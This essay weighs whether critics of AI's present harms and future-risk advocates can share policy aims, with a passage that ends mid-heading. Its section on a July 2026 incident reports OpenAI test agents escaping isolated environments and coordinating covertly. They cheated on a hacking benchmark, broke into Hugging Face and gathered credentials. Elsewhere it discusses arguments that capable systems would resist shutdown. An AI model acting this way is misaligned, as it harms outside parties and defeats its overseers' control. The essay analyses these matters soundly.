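# Can critics of AI's present harms and advocates focused on its future risks share a policy aim?

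## The two groups of critics and what a shared policy aim would be

Many people want governments to control artificial intelligence (AI) more tightly, but for different reasons. Some point out that existing systems already discriminate, help with surveillance, depend on badly paid work and hurt their users. Others worry about what more capable systems might do, including causing human extinction. The two groups have been arguing since at least 2016 about which problems are real and which deserve money and attention. Whether they could still want some of the same laws is a separate, more practical question.

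Present-harm critics base their case for AI policy mainly on harm that existing systems already do, while future-risk advocates base theirs mainly on what more capable systems could do. Journalists and academics often call the two sides "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Much of the future-risk case is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

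### A benefit score and a system nobody can stop

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines a computer model that the Dutch tax authorities used to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy. Civil servants then ran extra checks on the parents it picked out. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), which covers an official inquiry. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reviewed every application from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face checks or other enforcement, as NL Times reported in *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Most of the accused families had low incomes, and the scandal brought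 down the government, Amnesty International noted in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

Other governments are still testing similar tools. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model to help choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, its staff should review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab put the share of reviews that find a payment error at only 21 per cent. The department told Parliament in October 2026 that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is somewhat reassuring, though perhaps less than it sounds, because the Dutch model also only chose whom a civil servant would check.

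The typical future-risk concern is a system that its own developers cannot switch off. The mathematician Olle Häggström outlines the reasoning in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). A company might build a machine far better than any human at the skills that matter for taking control, including deception and persuasion. The machine's goals might differ from what people want, since in 2024 Häggström knew of no convincing plan for making the two match. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, so a capable enough system would resist being turned off, and it might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. Häggström grants that nobody has proved this mathematically, but he thinks the arguments are good enough that it would be foolish to ignore them.

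### The two statements of 2023

Most people outside the field first heard of the quarrel in the spring of 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 1,000 early signatures, and the total later passed 31,000. Within days, the researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models that the letter cited, replied through the DAIR Institute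 (2023) that they agreed with some of the recommendations but rejected the letter's account of the dangers.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its one sentence places the risk of extinction from AI among the world's priorities, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems.

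The six months passed without a pause, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and campaigners have since moved on from both documents to new joint statements in 2025 and 2026. But the habit of sorting people into two camps comes in large part from that spring.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

The two sets of concerns are usually called "near-term" and "long-term", but these names work badly. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) explained why three years before the letters. People who use these names conflate four different things: capabilities (whether a concern comes from current systems or much more advanced ones), impacts (whether the effects on society are immediate or much further ahead), certainty (how well anyone understands the problem) and extremity (how large the harm could be). All four are matters of degree, and a concern can be near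 one end of one scale and near the opposite end of another.

The benefit score and the unstoppable system come out like this:

| Dimension | Risk score for benefit claims | System its developers cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing and fairly simple | Far more advanced than current systems |
| Impacts | Begin at once, may last for decades | Might begin within years, could be permanent |
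| Certainty | Wrongful accusations well documented, lasting effect on inequality much less so | Disputed, rests largely on argument |
| Extremity | Ruinous for tens of thousands of families | Up to everyone alive, and later generations |

"Near-term" does not name a single property, because the benefit score sits at the near end of every row except the one on impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. The Dutch affair makes the question look reasonable, since some of the applications at issue date from 2014 and the official inquiry was still describing ruined lives ten years later. The "long-term" concern, meanwhile, may not be far off. Häggström recounts that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, whereas by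 2024 estimates were often in single-digit years. He proposes dropping the terminology. Forecasts like these could be badly wrong, but "long-term" still misdescribes what the forecasters believe.

The harm a system does is not very closely tied to its capability either. In 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, matched its child benefit records against airline data to find claimants who had left the country. It had dropped an early check of payroll records from its pilot. More than 8,000 people entitled to the money lost their payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. The auditors describe this as data matching and do not mention AI. Anyone who objects to the Dutch score because it cut off innocent families should object to the British scheme for much the same reason, however crude the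 software.

The confusion has also muddled at least one debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom as being about how important and tractable it is to work on the risk today, which a survey about timing could not settle.

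Unlike the other two dimensions, certainty and extremity have little to do with time. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as motives, and suggest that the tension between them is perhaps a central cause of the divide. People who want to work on the largest possible harms usually have to accept speculation, while those who insist on well-understood problems tend to pass over the most extreme ones.

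### Whether there are two camps at all

Some writers think better labels would not help, because the camps themselves are a caricature. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the division a false binary. They argue that the label "ethics" misleads because concern for distant future people is itself a position in moral philosophy. "Safety" misleads if it refers only to extinction, since a biased policing tool is a safety matter for the people it singles out. They also list participants who fit neither stereotype: open-source developers, security professionals, regulators, people in poorer countries, and enthusiasts who want AI development to go faster. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, also find the split arbitrary and unnecessary.

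Many people hold both concerns. The organisers of the extinction statement wrote that it was crucial to address the harm people already feel from AI, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). AlgorithmWatch, which works on current and immediate problems, commits to taking long-term risks seriously as well in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), but it rejects making artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level abilities) the sole focus. Even the pause letter's first footnote lists "Stochastic Parrots" next to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

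The objection is a good one against sorting people, but it is weaker against the idea that a real disagreement lies underneath. Bristow and colleagues themselves identify such a disagreement. Future-risk advocates generally think that continued progress will eventually make uncontrollable systems possible, while present-harm critics put the chance in the foreseeable future at negligible or nil. This affects how urgent each group considers the matter and which regulations it considers proportionate. The two labels are therefore still useful, provided that they describe the main basis of someone's case for a policy and not everything that person cares about.

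### Diagnosis, goal, policy and priority

"Can the two sides agree?" is too vague to answer, because there are at least four things they might agree on.

One possible form of agreement is a shared diagnosis of what is going wrong and why. The two texts of March 2023 differ widely on this. The pause letter describes a race to build digital minds that nobody can reliably control. The DAIR Institute's reply traces the harm to people and corporations who deploy automated systems, and treats talk of powerful digital minds as part of the problem. Diagnoses can differ even over a single well-documented scandal, as in the Dutch case. Amnesty International stresses discrimination through an unregulated algorithm, while the official inquiry, as DutchNews.nl reports it, puts much of the blame on a government that acted illegally and on politicians and journalists who whipped up alarm about fraud. Both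 accounts may well be right, but they suggest different remedies.

Agreement on the ultimate goal is easier to reach but less useful. Nearly everyone in this debate wants AI to be developed responsibly. Bristow and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, which is general enough for most people to accept, and a conception, which is a particular interpretation of it. "Responsible AI" is a concept, and the two groups hold different conceptions of it. Future-risk advocates lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while present-harm critics lean towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

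A specific policy is something a legislature could pass or reject, such as a duty to watermark synthetic media. The pause letter called for watermarking, and the DAIR reply singled this out as a recommendation its writers agreed with. They endorsed it in the same week they rejected the letter's diagnosis, and neither side changed its mind about the future.

Priority is the ranking of one policy or problem above another. Hinton has said that he considers the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but that these are happening now and demand urgent action (quoted in Häggström). A person with that ranking can vote for every proposed anti-discrimination measure. The extinction statement is a claim about priority and contains no policy, so a person can refuse to sign it and still support many of the laws its signatories would like.

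A shared policy aim is a specific policy that each side prefers to the status quo by its own standards, even if their reasons differ and it is neither side's first choice. For example, a present-harm critic might most want a ban on risk scores in welfare, while a future-risk advocate might most want a halt to the largest training runs. If both rank mandatory independent audits second and the current law last, both gain when an audit law passes. The policy has to be specific because an audit for discrimination is a different exercise from an audit of whether a system would evade shutdown, so two groups that both support "audits" might want different policies.

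The pause itself does less well on this test. It would not have covered systems already on the market, as the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) made clear, so a tax office could have kept using a discriminatory risk model for the full six months. The benefit score was therefore no reason for a critic to support the pause, though they might have had others.

Disagreement about which risks to prioritize does little harm as long as both sides' policies can pass. Sætra and Danaher think the two sides might even form a strategic alliance to pass regulation that addresses both sets of risks while it is politically possible. Disagreement matters more when policies compete, for instance because a parliament has time for only one AI bill. An audit law for the most advanced models may then displace a discrimination bill, and a critic of present harms who prefers the audit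 law to the status quo may well prefer the discrimination bill to both.

How often this happens depends on whether attention and resources are fixed. If they are, Häggström points out, every gain for one field is a loss for the other. If worry about one kind of harm draws more attention to AI as a whole, some of that attention may spill over and benefit both fields. In 2024, he considered this an open empirical question.

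## Judging AI by what exists and judging it by what could happen

The worry that one kind of harm takes attention away from another is older than the quarrel over AI. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, raised it about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, in *If and Then* (2007). Ethicists were then debating whether people would have a right to treatments that made them immortal, and how mind-reading machines would affect privacy. Nordmann thought they were squandering scarce attention on things that might never exist. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) still presents him as the most prominent critic of what philosophers call speculative ethics.

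Critics of AI's present harms start with people who have already been harmed. A parent whom the Dutch tax office wrongly accused of fraud has a claim against a particular institution for a particular sum, and nobody needs a forecast to establish it. The possible victims of a future AI catastrophe have no such claim, because nobody can say who they are, who will have wronged them or whether the catastrophe will happen. On this view, a legislature should attend to the parents first.

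### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann's complaint is about a pattern of inference, which he calls foreshortening the conditional. It goes roughly like this:

1. Someone states a conditional: if a certain technology existed, a certain problem would follow. This is often true.
2. Something makes the "if" look likelier than the evidence warrants.
3. The "if" drops out, and the problem now looks like one that will arise.
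4. Since the problem is on its way, people must act on it now, and anyone who declines looks irresponsible.

In his sharpest example, if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That is a fair question about a hypothetical case. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing is already complicit in murder, however remote the prospect.

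The argument depends mostly on step 2, and Nordmann collects several ways of taking that step. Participants at a workshop on brain–computer interfaces noted that totally immobilised patients had gone from sending 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and that at a similar rate of progress they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. The workshop's minutes contained no claim that the trend would hold, but readers used to the steady doubling of computer power could assume it would. Other writers assume that engineers can build anything that breaks no law of nature.

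Nordmann also objects to reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann compares this argument to creationists' demand for equal standing because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. He points out that people who warned about global warming had to produce evidence that the trend was real before anyone was obliged to respond.

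If *p* is the chance that someone builds the technology and *q* is the chance that it then causes the harm, the risk from that route is *p* × *q*. Foreshortening is the error of setting *p* at 1. Correcting it does not require setting *p* at 0, and careful versions of the future-risk argument account for *p*.

Nordmann thinks that foreshortening also hides who is making the decisions. He cites a 2006 *Guardian* article, with a headline about there being no stop button in the race to re-engineer humans, that treated the technology as an irresistible force of nature. This framing leaves out the investors who would pay for the technology and the public that would have to accept it. People then ask only how to prepare, and not who wants the technology or why. Present-harm critics make much the same complaint about predictions of machines taking over.

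He would rather treat each vision as a demand on the present and ask how credible it is and whether it solves a problem that people acknowledge. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) repeated the warning against speculative ethics and, according to *From Nano to Quantum* (2025), proposed a "reality check" on a technology's promises before any ethical debate about them. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, makes a related distinction between moral theory and applied ethics. A moral theorist may use an extreme example to test a principle that is supposed to hold even in extreme circumstances. In applied ethics, which clearly includes AI policy, unrealistic scenarios are harder to justify, and they do harm if they divert attention from more urgent issues.

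One of Nordmann's objections does not carry over to AI. He argues that talk of enhanced humans is unintelligible because nobody can really imagine being something other than what they are, but people can imagine extinction. His scepticism has also held up unevenly. The brain–computer interfaces did not reach the speed of speech by 2020, but Bostrom's suggestion that intelligent machines might arrive within 50 years, which Nordmann called incredible, looks much less fanciful with thirty of those years left. Nordmann also accepts reasonable extrapolations, and one of his tests is whether they underwrite research that somebody is funding now. The pursuit of more capable AI easily passes that test. A follower of Nordmann in 2026 therefore has good reason to question what AI companies promise, but less reason to treat the whole subject as fiction.

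### Harms that leave no chance to learn

The best-known philosophical case for looking further ahead comes from *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), by the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas argued that earlier ethics could limit itself to neighbours and the near future because human actions had little effect beyond them. Modern technology has effects that reach further than anyone can predict, so he thought people with that much power had a duty to imagine those distant effects. Where humanity's survival is at stake, he wanted them to give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. He accepted that people may gamble with their own property, but he thought nobody had the right to gamble with the existence of everyone else.

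Jonas called this a heuristics of fear. He saw a serious use for science fiction, because a well-informed story can show people what they stand to lose before they lose it. He also anticipated that when people prevent a disaster by warning about it, others will unfairly mock them for having been wrong.

Governments usually learn how to regulate a technology from its failures. Investigators examine a crashed aircraft, for example, and the next one is safer. But nobody would be left to investigate an extinction, and developers who could not stop a system might have little chance to correct their mistake. A government that waits for documented harm therefore accepts these risks in the meantime, even if catastrophe is unlikely. Acting early also has drawbacks, which may be hard to see afterwards because nobody can observe the benefits of a system that was never built.

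In 2008, the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann that if ethicists had to avoid speculative scenarios, scientific progress would go without ethical guidance and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. She thought the focus on speculation distracted from the real question, which is whether people concentrate on what is most valuable. Whether an issue is current or likely doesn't settle that. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis already justifies preparing for a very unlikely outcome if the harm would be severe enough, so a precautionary rule limited to "credible" threats can miss dangers that cost–benefit analysis would cover.

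Roache has a good answer to the complaint about scarce attention, since scarcity is a reason to use attention well but doesn't favor present problems. Her reply is weaker against the charge of credulity. Comparing a remote catastrophe with a present injustice requires some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, and Nordmann's main point was that rhetoric inflates that estimate.

The two sides' disagreement involves at least three separate questions: what counts as evidence, how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss, and whether people who are not yet born count as much as people who are. Both sides tend to present these as one choice between caring about the present and caring about the future, but someone can side with Nordmann on evidence and with Bostrom on future people, or the other way round.

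### What counts as evidence

Records and testimony establish present harms. The evidence for future harms is a mixture of argument, experiments on today's systems and expert judgement, and critics can reasonably ask whether this counts as evidence at all. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, thinks it must. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The day before, engineers at the firm that supplied the seals had argued for hours that the launch was too dangerous, although they had no large statistical trials to rely on. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk nearer one in 100.

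The engineers were right, though they lacked data a sceptic might have demanded. But Price admits that they had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that worries him. He also admits that leading AI researchers disagree about the danger. *Challenger* shows why managers should listen to people who understand a specific mechanism of failure, but it is less helpful when the mechanism is in dispute.

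Philosophers do dispute it. Häggström's reasoning about a system that resists being switched off belongs to a family of arguments about instrumental convergence, which hold that agents with very different goals would all find the same few things useful, above all power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises a version by Joe Carlsmith with six premises: building powerful agents will become feasible; there will be strong incentives to build them; agents with the wrong goals will be much easier to build than agents with the right ones; some of them will seek power over people; this will grow until humanity has lost all power; and that will be an existential catastrophe. All six must hold, so if each had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a chance of about 26 per cent.

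Thorstad argues that defenders of the premise about seeking power slide between three claims of very different strength:

- Goal realization: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of getting what it wants, for a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

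Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. One has to show that an agent's other values would not hold it back before inferring goal pursuit from goal realization. Predicting catastrophe also requires showing that the agent would accept disempowering everyone to achieve its goals.

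The usual way to fill these gaps is to point out that developers often fail to give a system the goals they intended. One agent, rewarded in training for opening chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible that gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad accepts that goals will go wrong to some degree, but doubts they will go wrong as badly as the argument requires, since many of the real examples come from very simple systems and language models have a fair grasp of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

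Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to prove the claim mathematically. They modelled power as an agent's ability to reach valuable states in future, and aimed to show that most reward functions (the rules that score an agent's behaviour in training) favour keeping options open. Being switched off closes options, so an agent with such a reward function would tend to avoid it. Thorstad contends that this too fails to show that agents would pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe, because an agent can prefer to keep its own options open without wanting to take away everyone else's.

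Thorstad's distinctions are hard to fault, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who treats takeover as the default outcome. The conversation with GPT-4o is the weakest part of the case, because a model's answer to a question about its conduct is poor evidence of what it would do in the middle of a long task. The objections show that the leading arguments do not establish catastrophe, but they don't show that catastrophe is improbable. Thorstad wants a strong argument before anyone accepts so strong a claim, while Price wants one before anyone dismisses it. These demands are compatible, because a claim can have enough support to deserve attention without having enough to be believed.

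### A small chance of an enormous loss

Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Institutions already follow this rule. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price answers complaints like Nordmann's by arguing that the burden of proof should be unequal when one kind of error is worse than the other. He suggests commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

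In a 2013 paper, Bostrom drew the much more demanding conclusion that reducing existential risk should dominate other concerns for anyone who wants to benefit humanity as a whole. He supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a century, this gives 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation, which is the reduction in probability multiplied by the number of lives at stake. He considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

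Multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes can justify almost anything. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands a wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation, but philosophers disagree about what.

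Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. If he is right, Pascal's mugging is irrelevant, and so is most of the philosophical puzzle about small chances. But the two sides still disagree about the evidence for those probabilities. For present-harm critics who put the chance of uncontrollable AI at zero, the expected harm is also zero. Price's rule also identifies what a government cannot ignore, but not how much to spend or which law to pass. This limits its use, because engineered pandemics and nuclear war would meet the same low threshold.

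### Whether future people count equally

Bostrom's enormous figure comes almost entirely from people who do not exist. Many find it implausible that these people should outweigh everyone alive, and some philosophers whom Thorstad cites hold that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better. Jonas thought that people who do not exist can have no rights. He avoided the issue by basing the duty on an obligation to make sure that humanity continues, which one can accept without adding up any future lives.

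How much this matters depends on how large the probabilities are. The table shows Bostrom's calculation repeated for the roughly eight billion people alive now.

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 100 million |
| One tenth of a percentage point | 8 million | 10 trillion |
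| One percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |

Cutting the risk of human extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 80 of the people now alive. Nobody would reorganise world politics for that, so the case for doing it depends on counting future people. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected eight million people now alive, and a government that could achieve this at a reasonable cost would normally act without first considering future generations.

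Timing matters for the same reason. A catastrophe a century from now would kill almost nobody who is alive today, so the case for preventing it depends on what the living owe to later generations. But if the shorter forecasts that Häggström described are right, nearly everyone at risk has already been born, including the parents whom the Dutch tax office accused. Price's comparison of seven astronauts with eight billion people doesn't require a theory of what we owe to future generations.

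The forecasts may be wrong, which is again a question of evidence. Even if they are right, some disagreement about future people would remain. More capable AI could greatly benefit the living, for instance through earlier medical treatments, and someone who counts only the living might accept more risk to get those treatments sooner. Waiting can also have value when a choice is irreversible and more information is coming, which economists call quasi-option value. But a future-risk advocate who expects short timelines need not hold any unusual view about the unborn, so critics who reject the whole position because they reject Bostrom's arithmetic address only one version of it.

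### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI escaping its test environment and attacking strangers was a standard example of speculation until it happened in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, were supposed to work on isolated computers, but they got onto the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

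The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an improvised message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among those 198. Many agents looked for the answers elsewhere. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but kept going because they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The attack on Hugging Face therefore did not improve their scores.

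This established that AI agents can get past their developer's controls, work together through a channel nobody gave them, and harm an outside party, all without a human telling them to. These points had previously been matters of argument. By the standards of the present-focused stance, this is a documented injury with an identifiable victim.

The attack on Hugging Face also has some bearing on Thorstad's argument. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which is a fairly plain case of goal pursuit. One agent's reasoning text described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion still grew over the following days. A model's ability to recognise the right moral reason is therefore less reassuring than Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o might suggest.

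But the incident did not show a machine seeking power over people or resisting being switched off, and nothing in the record comes close to catastrophic goal pursuit. OpenAI says the models were running with reduced safeguards, so the case is weak evidence about products in ordinary use. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's explanation of the causes is partly tentative, and the outside investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, looked at 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had defined. An argument that goes straight from this break-in to human extinction still skips unproven steps, although fewer than it once did.

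The two sides have read the event in predictable ways. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who works at a research institute critical of the technology industry, blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering. She thinks talk of machine autonomy or intent conveniently lets the company escape responsibility while making its products look powerful. Some evidence supports her, since OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On the other side, one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one anybody gets.

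The two readings are compatible. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company itself described a failure of alignment (making a system behave as its developers intend) as much as one of security. Even if a company was negligent in securing a system, it is still worth knowing that the system will try to get past its limits. Khlaaf's reading is the better guide to who should answer for what happened in July. But her emphasis on responsibility is little help in judging what later systems might do, because a company can be careless with a dangerous system as easily as with a harmless one.

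### Why different reasons can support the same policy

A bill might require AI companies to isolate systems during testing, keep records of what those systems do, and promptly notify any outside victims. Someone who shares Khlaaf's view could support it because companies should answer for damage they cause. Someone who shares the investigator's view could support it because a later escape might be much worse. They could both vote for the bill while still disagreeing about the evidence for catastrophe and what people today owe future generations.

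A reason generally supports a policy only when combined with beliefs about what the policy would do. People can therefore agree on a law for incompatible reasons, which political theorists call an incompletely theorized agreement. Conversely, two people equally afraid of extinction may want opposite policies if one thinks all companies should stop and the other thinks the most careful company should stay ahead.

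The two voters' reasons may not lead them to support the same policy, and even when they do, the voters can still disagree over details. The first voter might want the testing bill to cover a welfare agency's risk score, while the second might want to exempt every system too weak to escape human control. Whether a bill can pass despite that disagreement depends on its text and on what else the legislature could spend its time on.

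## The case that warnings about future AI harm the people it already affects

Some critics of AI's present harms doubt predictions of extinction and also think that publicising them is itself harmful to the people AI systems already mistreat. They think the warnings make a legislature with time for only one AI bill more likely to choose the wrong one. If these critics are right, someone who cares about the Dutch parents should stay out of any campaign that talks about extinction, even one whose demands look useful.

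The best-known statement of this view came in March 2023 from the group that wrote "Stochastic Parrots", including the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the linguist Emily Bender. Writing through the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded, they complained that the pause letter addressed none of the harm already under way. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were reproducing old forms of oppression, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants who face automated border controls, gig workers, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what the models produce. "Ignoring active harms right now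 is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Critics of this kind make four claims about what the warnings do, and each needs its own evidence:

- They advertise the products by making them sound powerful.
- They help companies get rules that suit them.
- They move responsibility from firms to machines.
- They take attention and money away from present harm.

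Someone can accept any of these and reject the rest.

### Where the goal of general AI came from

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the trouble to people's reasons for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of several of these look forward to technology that will take people beyond their biological limits. Effective altruists try to do the most good by impartial calculation, and longtermists think effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions.

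In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think that many of the eugenicists' attitudes, including racism and ableism, remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They say talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. Torres also holds that effective altruists have a vision of the future "more or less identical" to that of effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Anyone who accepts these arguments will see allying with advocates focused on future risks as allying with one wing of the movement that builds the systems.

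An idea's origins are weak evidence about whether it is true, and a person can fear losing control of AI without holding any of the seven beliefs. But Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on origins. They write in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society has reposted, that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, whereas nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. An inspector can compare a benefits model with the decisions it is supposed to make, but a system that is supposed to do anything has no defined set of tasks to check it against.

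This is a strong argument, and future-risk advocates have little reason to resist it. It counts against building AGI until somebody can say what it is for and how to test it, which is close to what the signatories of the pause letter wanted. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, have pursued the point about definitions. They write that talk of AGI was supposed to give the field a shared goal but has mired it in controversy.

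### Alarm as advertising

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works with Gebru at DAIR, argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that anyone who warns that a product might end humanity is also claiming that it is extraordinarily powerful. Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* summarises their reasoning that stories of doom suggest AI has immense powers, so the public must entrust its fate to the people who make it, who become "heroes out to save humanity". Bender was just as critical in a later interview, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), where she said that by "AI" companies mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

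Hanna and Bender had earlier described how corporate research feeds the alarm, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. A corporate lab publishes an impressive report on a model that outsiders cannot check because the company keeps the training data secret. People worried about extinction then cite the report as evidence that machines are becoming dangerous. Hanna and Bender's examples are a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI's own reports on the same model. The DAIR writers think the exaggeration also harms people, because those who believe there is a mind behind the text trust it uncritically.

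Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which rebuilds the critics' case as a set of premises and tests each one. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they have a stake in the answer. They accept that investment boomed, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that warnings caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted investors and worried other people. They add that many warnings do not depend on an all-powerful machine, because a fairly ordinary language model could help someone make a biological weapon.

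They are probably right about the main cause of the boom. The claim could still be partly true, because alarm could add to existing excitement, and nobody in this exchange has measured how much. A bigger problem for the critics is that the claim holds only if the powers are imaginary. Hanna and Bender compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give stock answers to any question, and call machines that go rogue a fantasy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 do not fit this description well. A company may well enjoy the publicity from calling its own model dangerous, but doing so is misleading advertising only if the model is safe.

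### Rules that suit the companies

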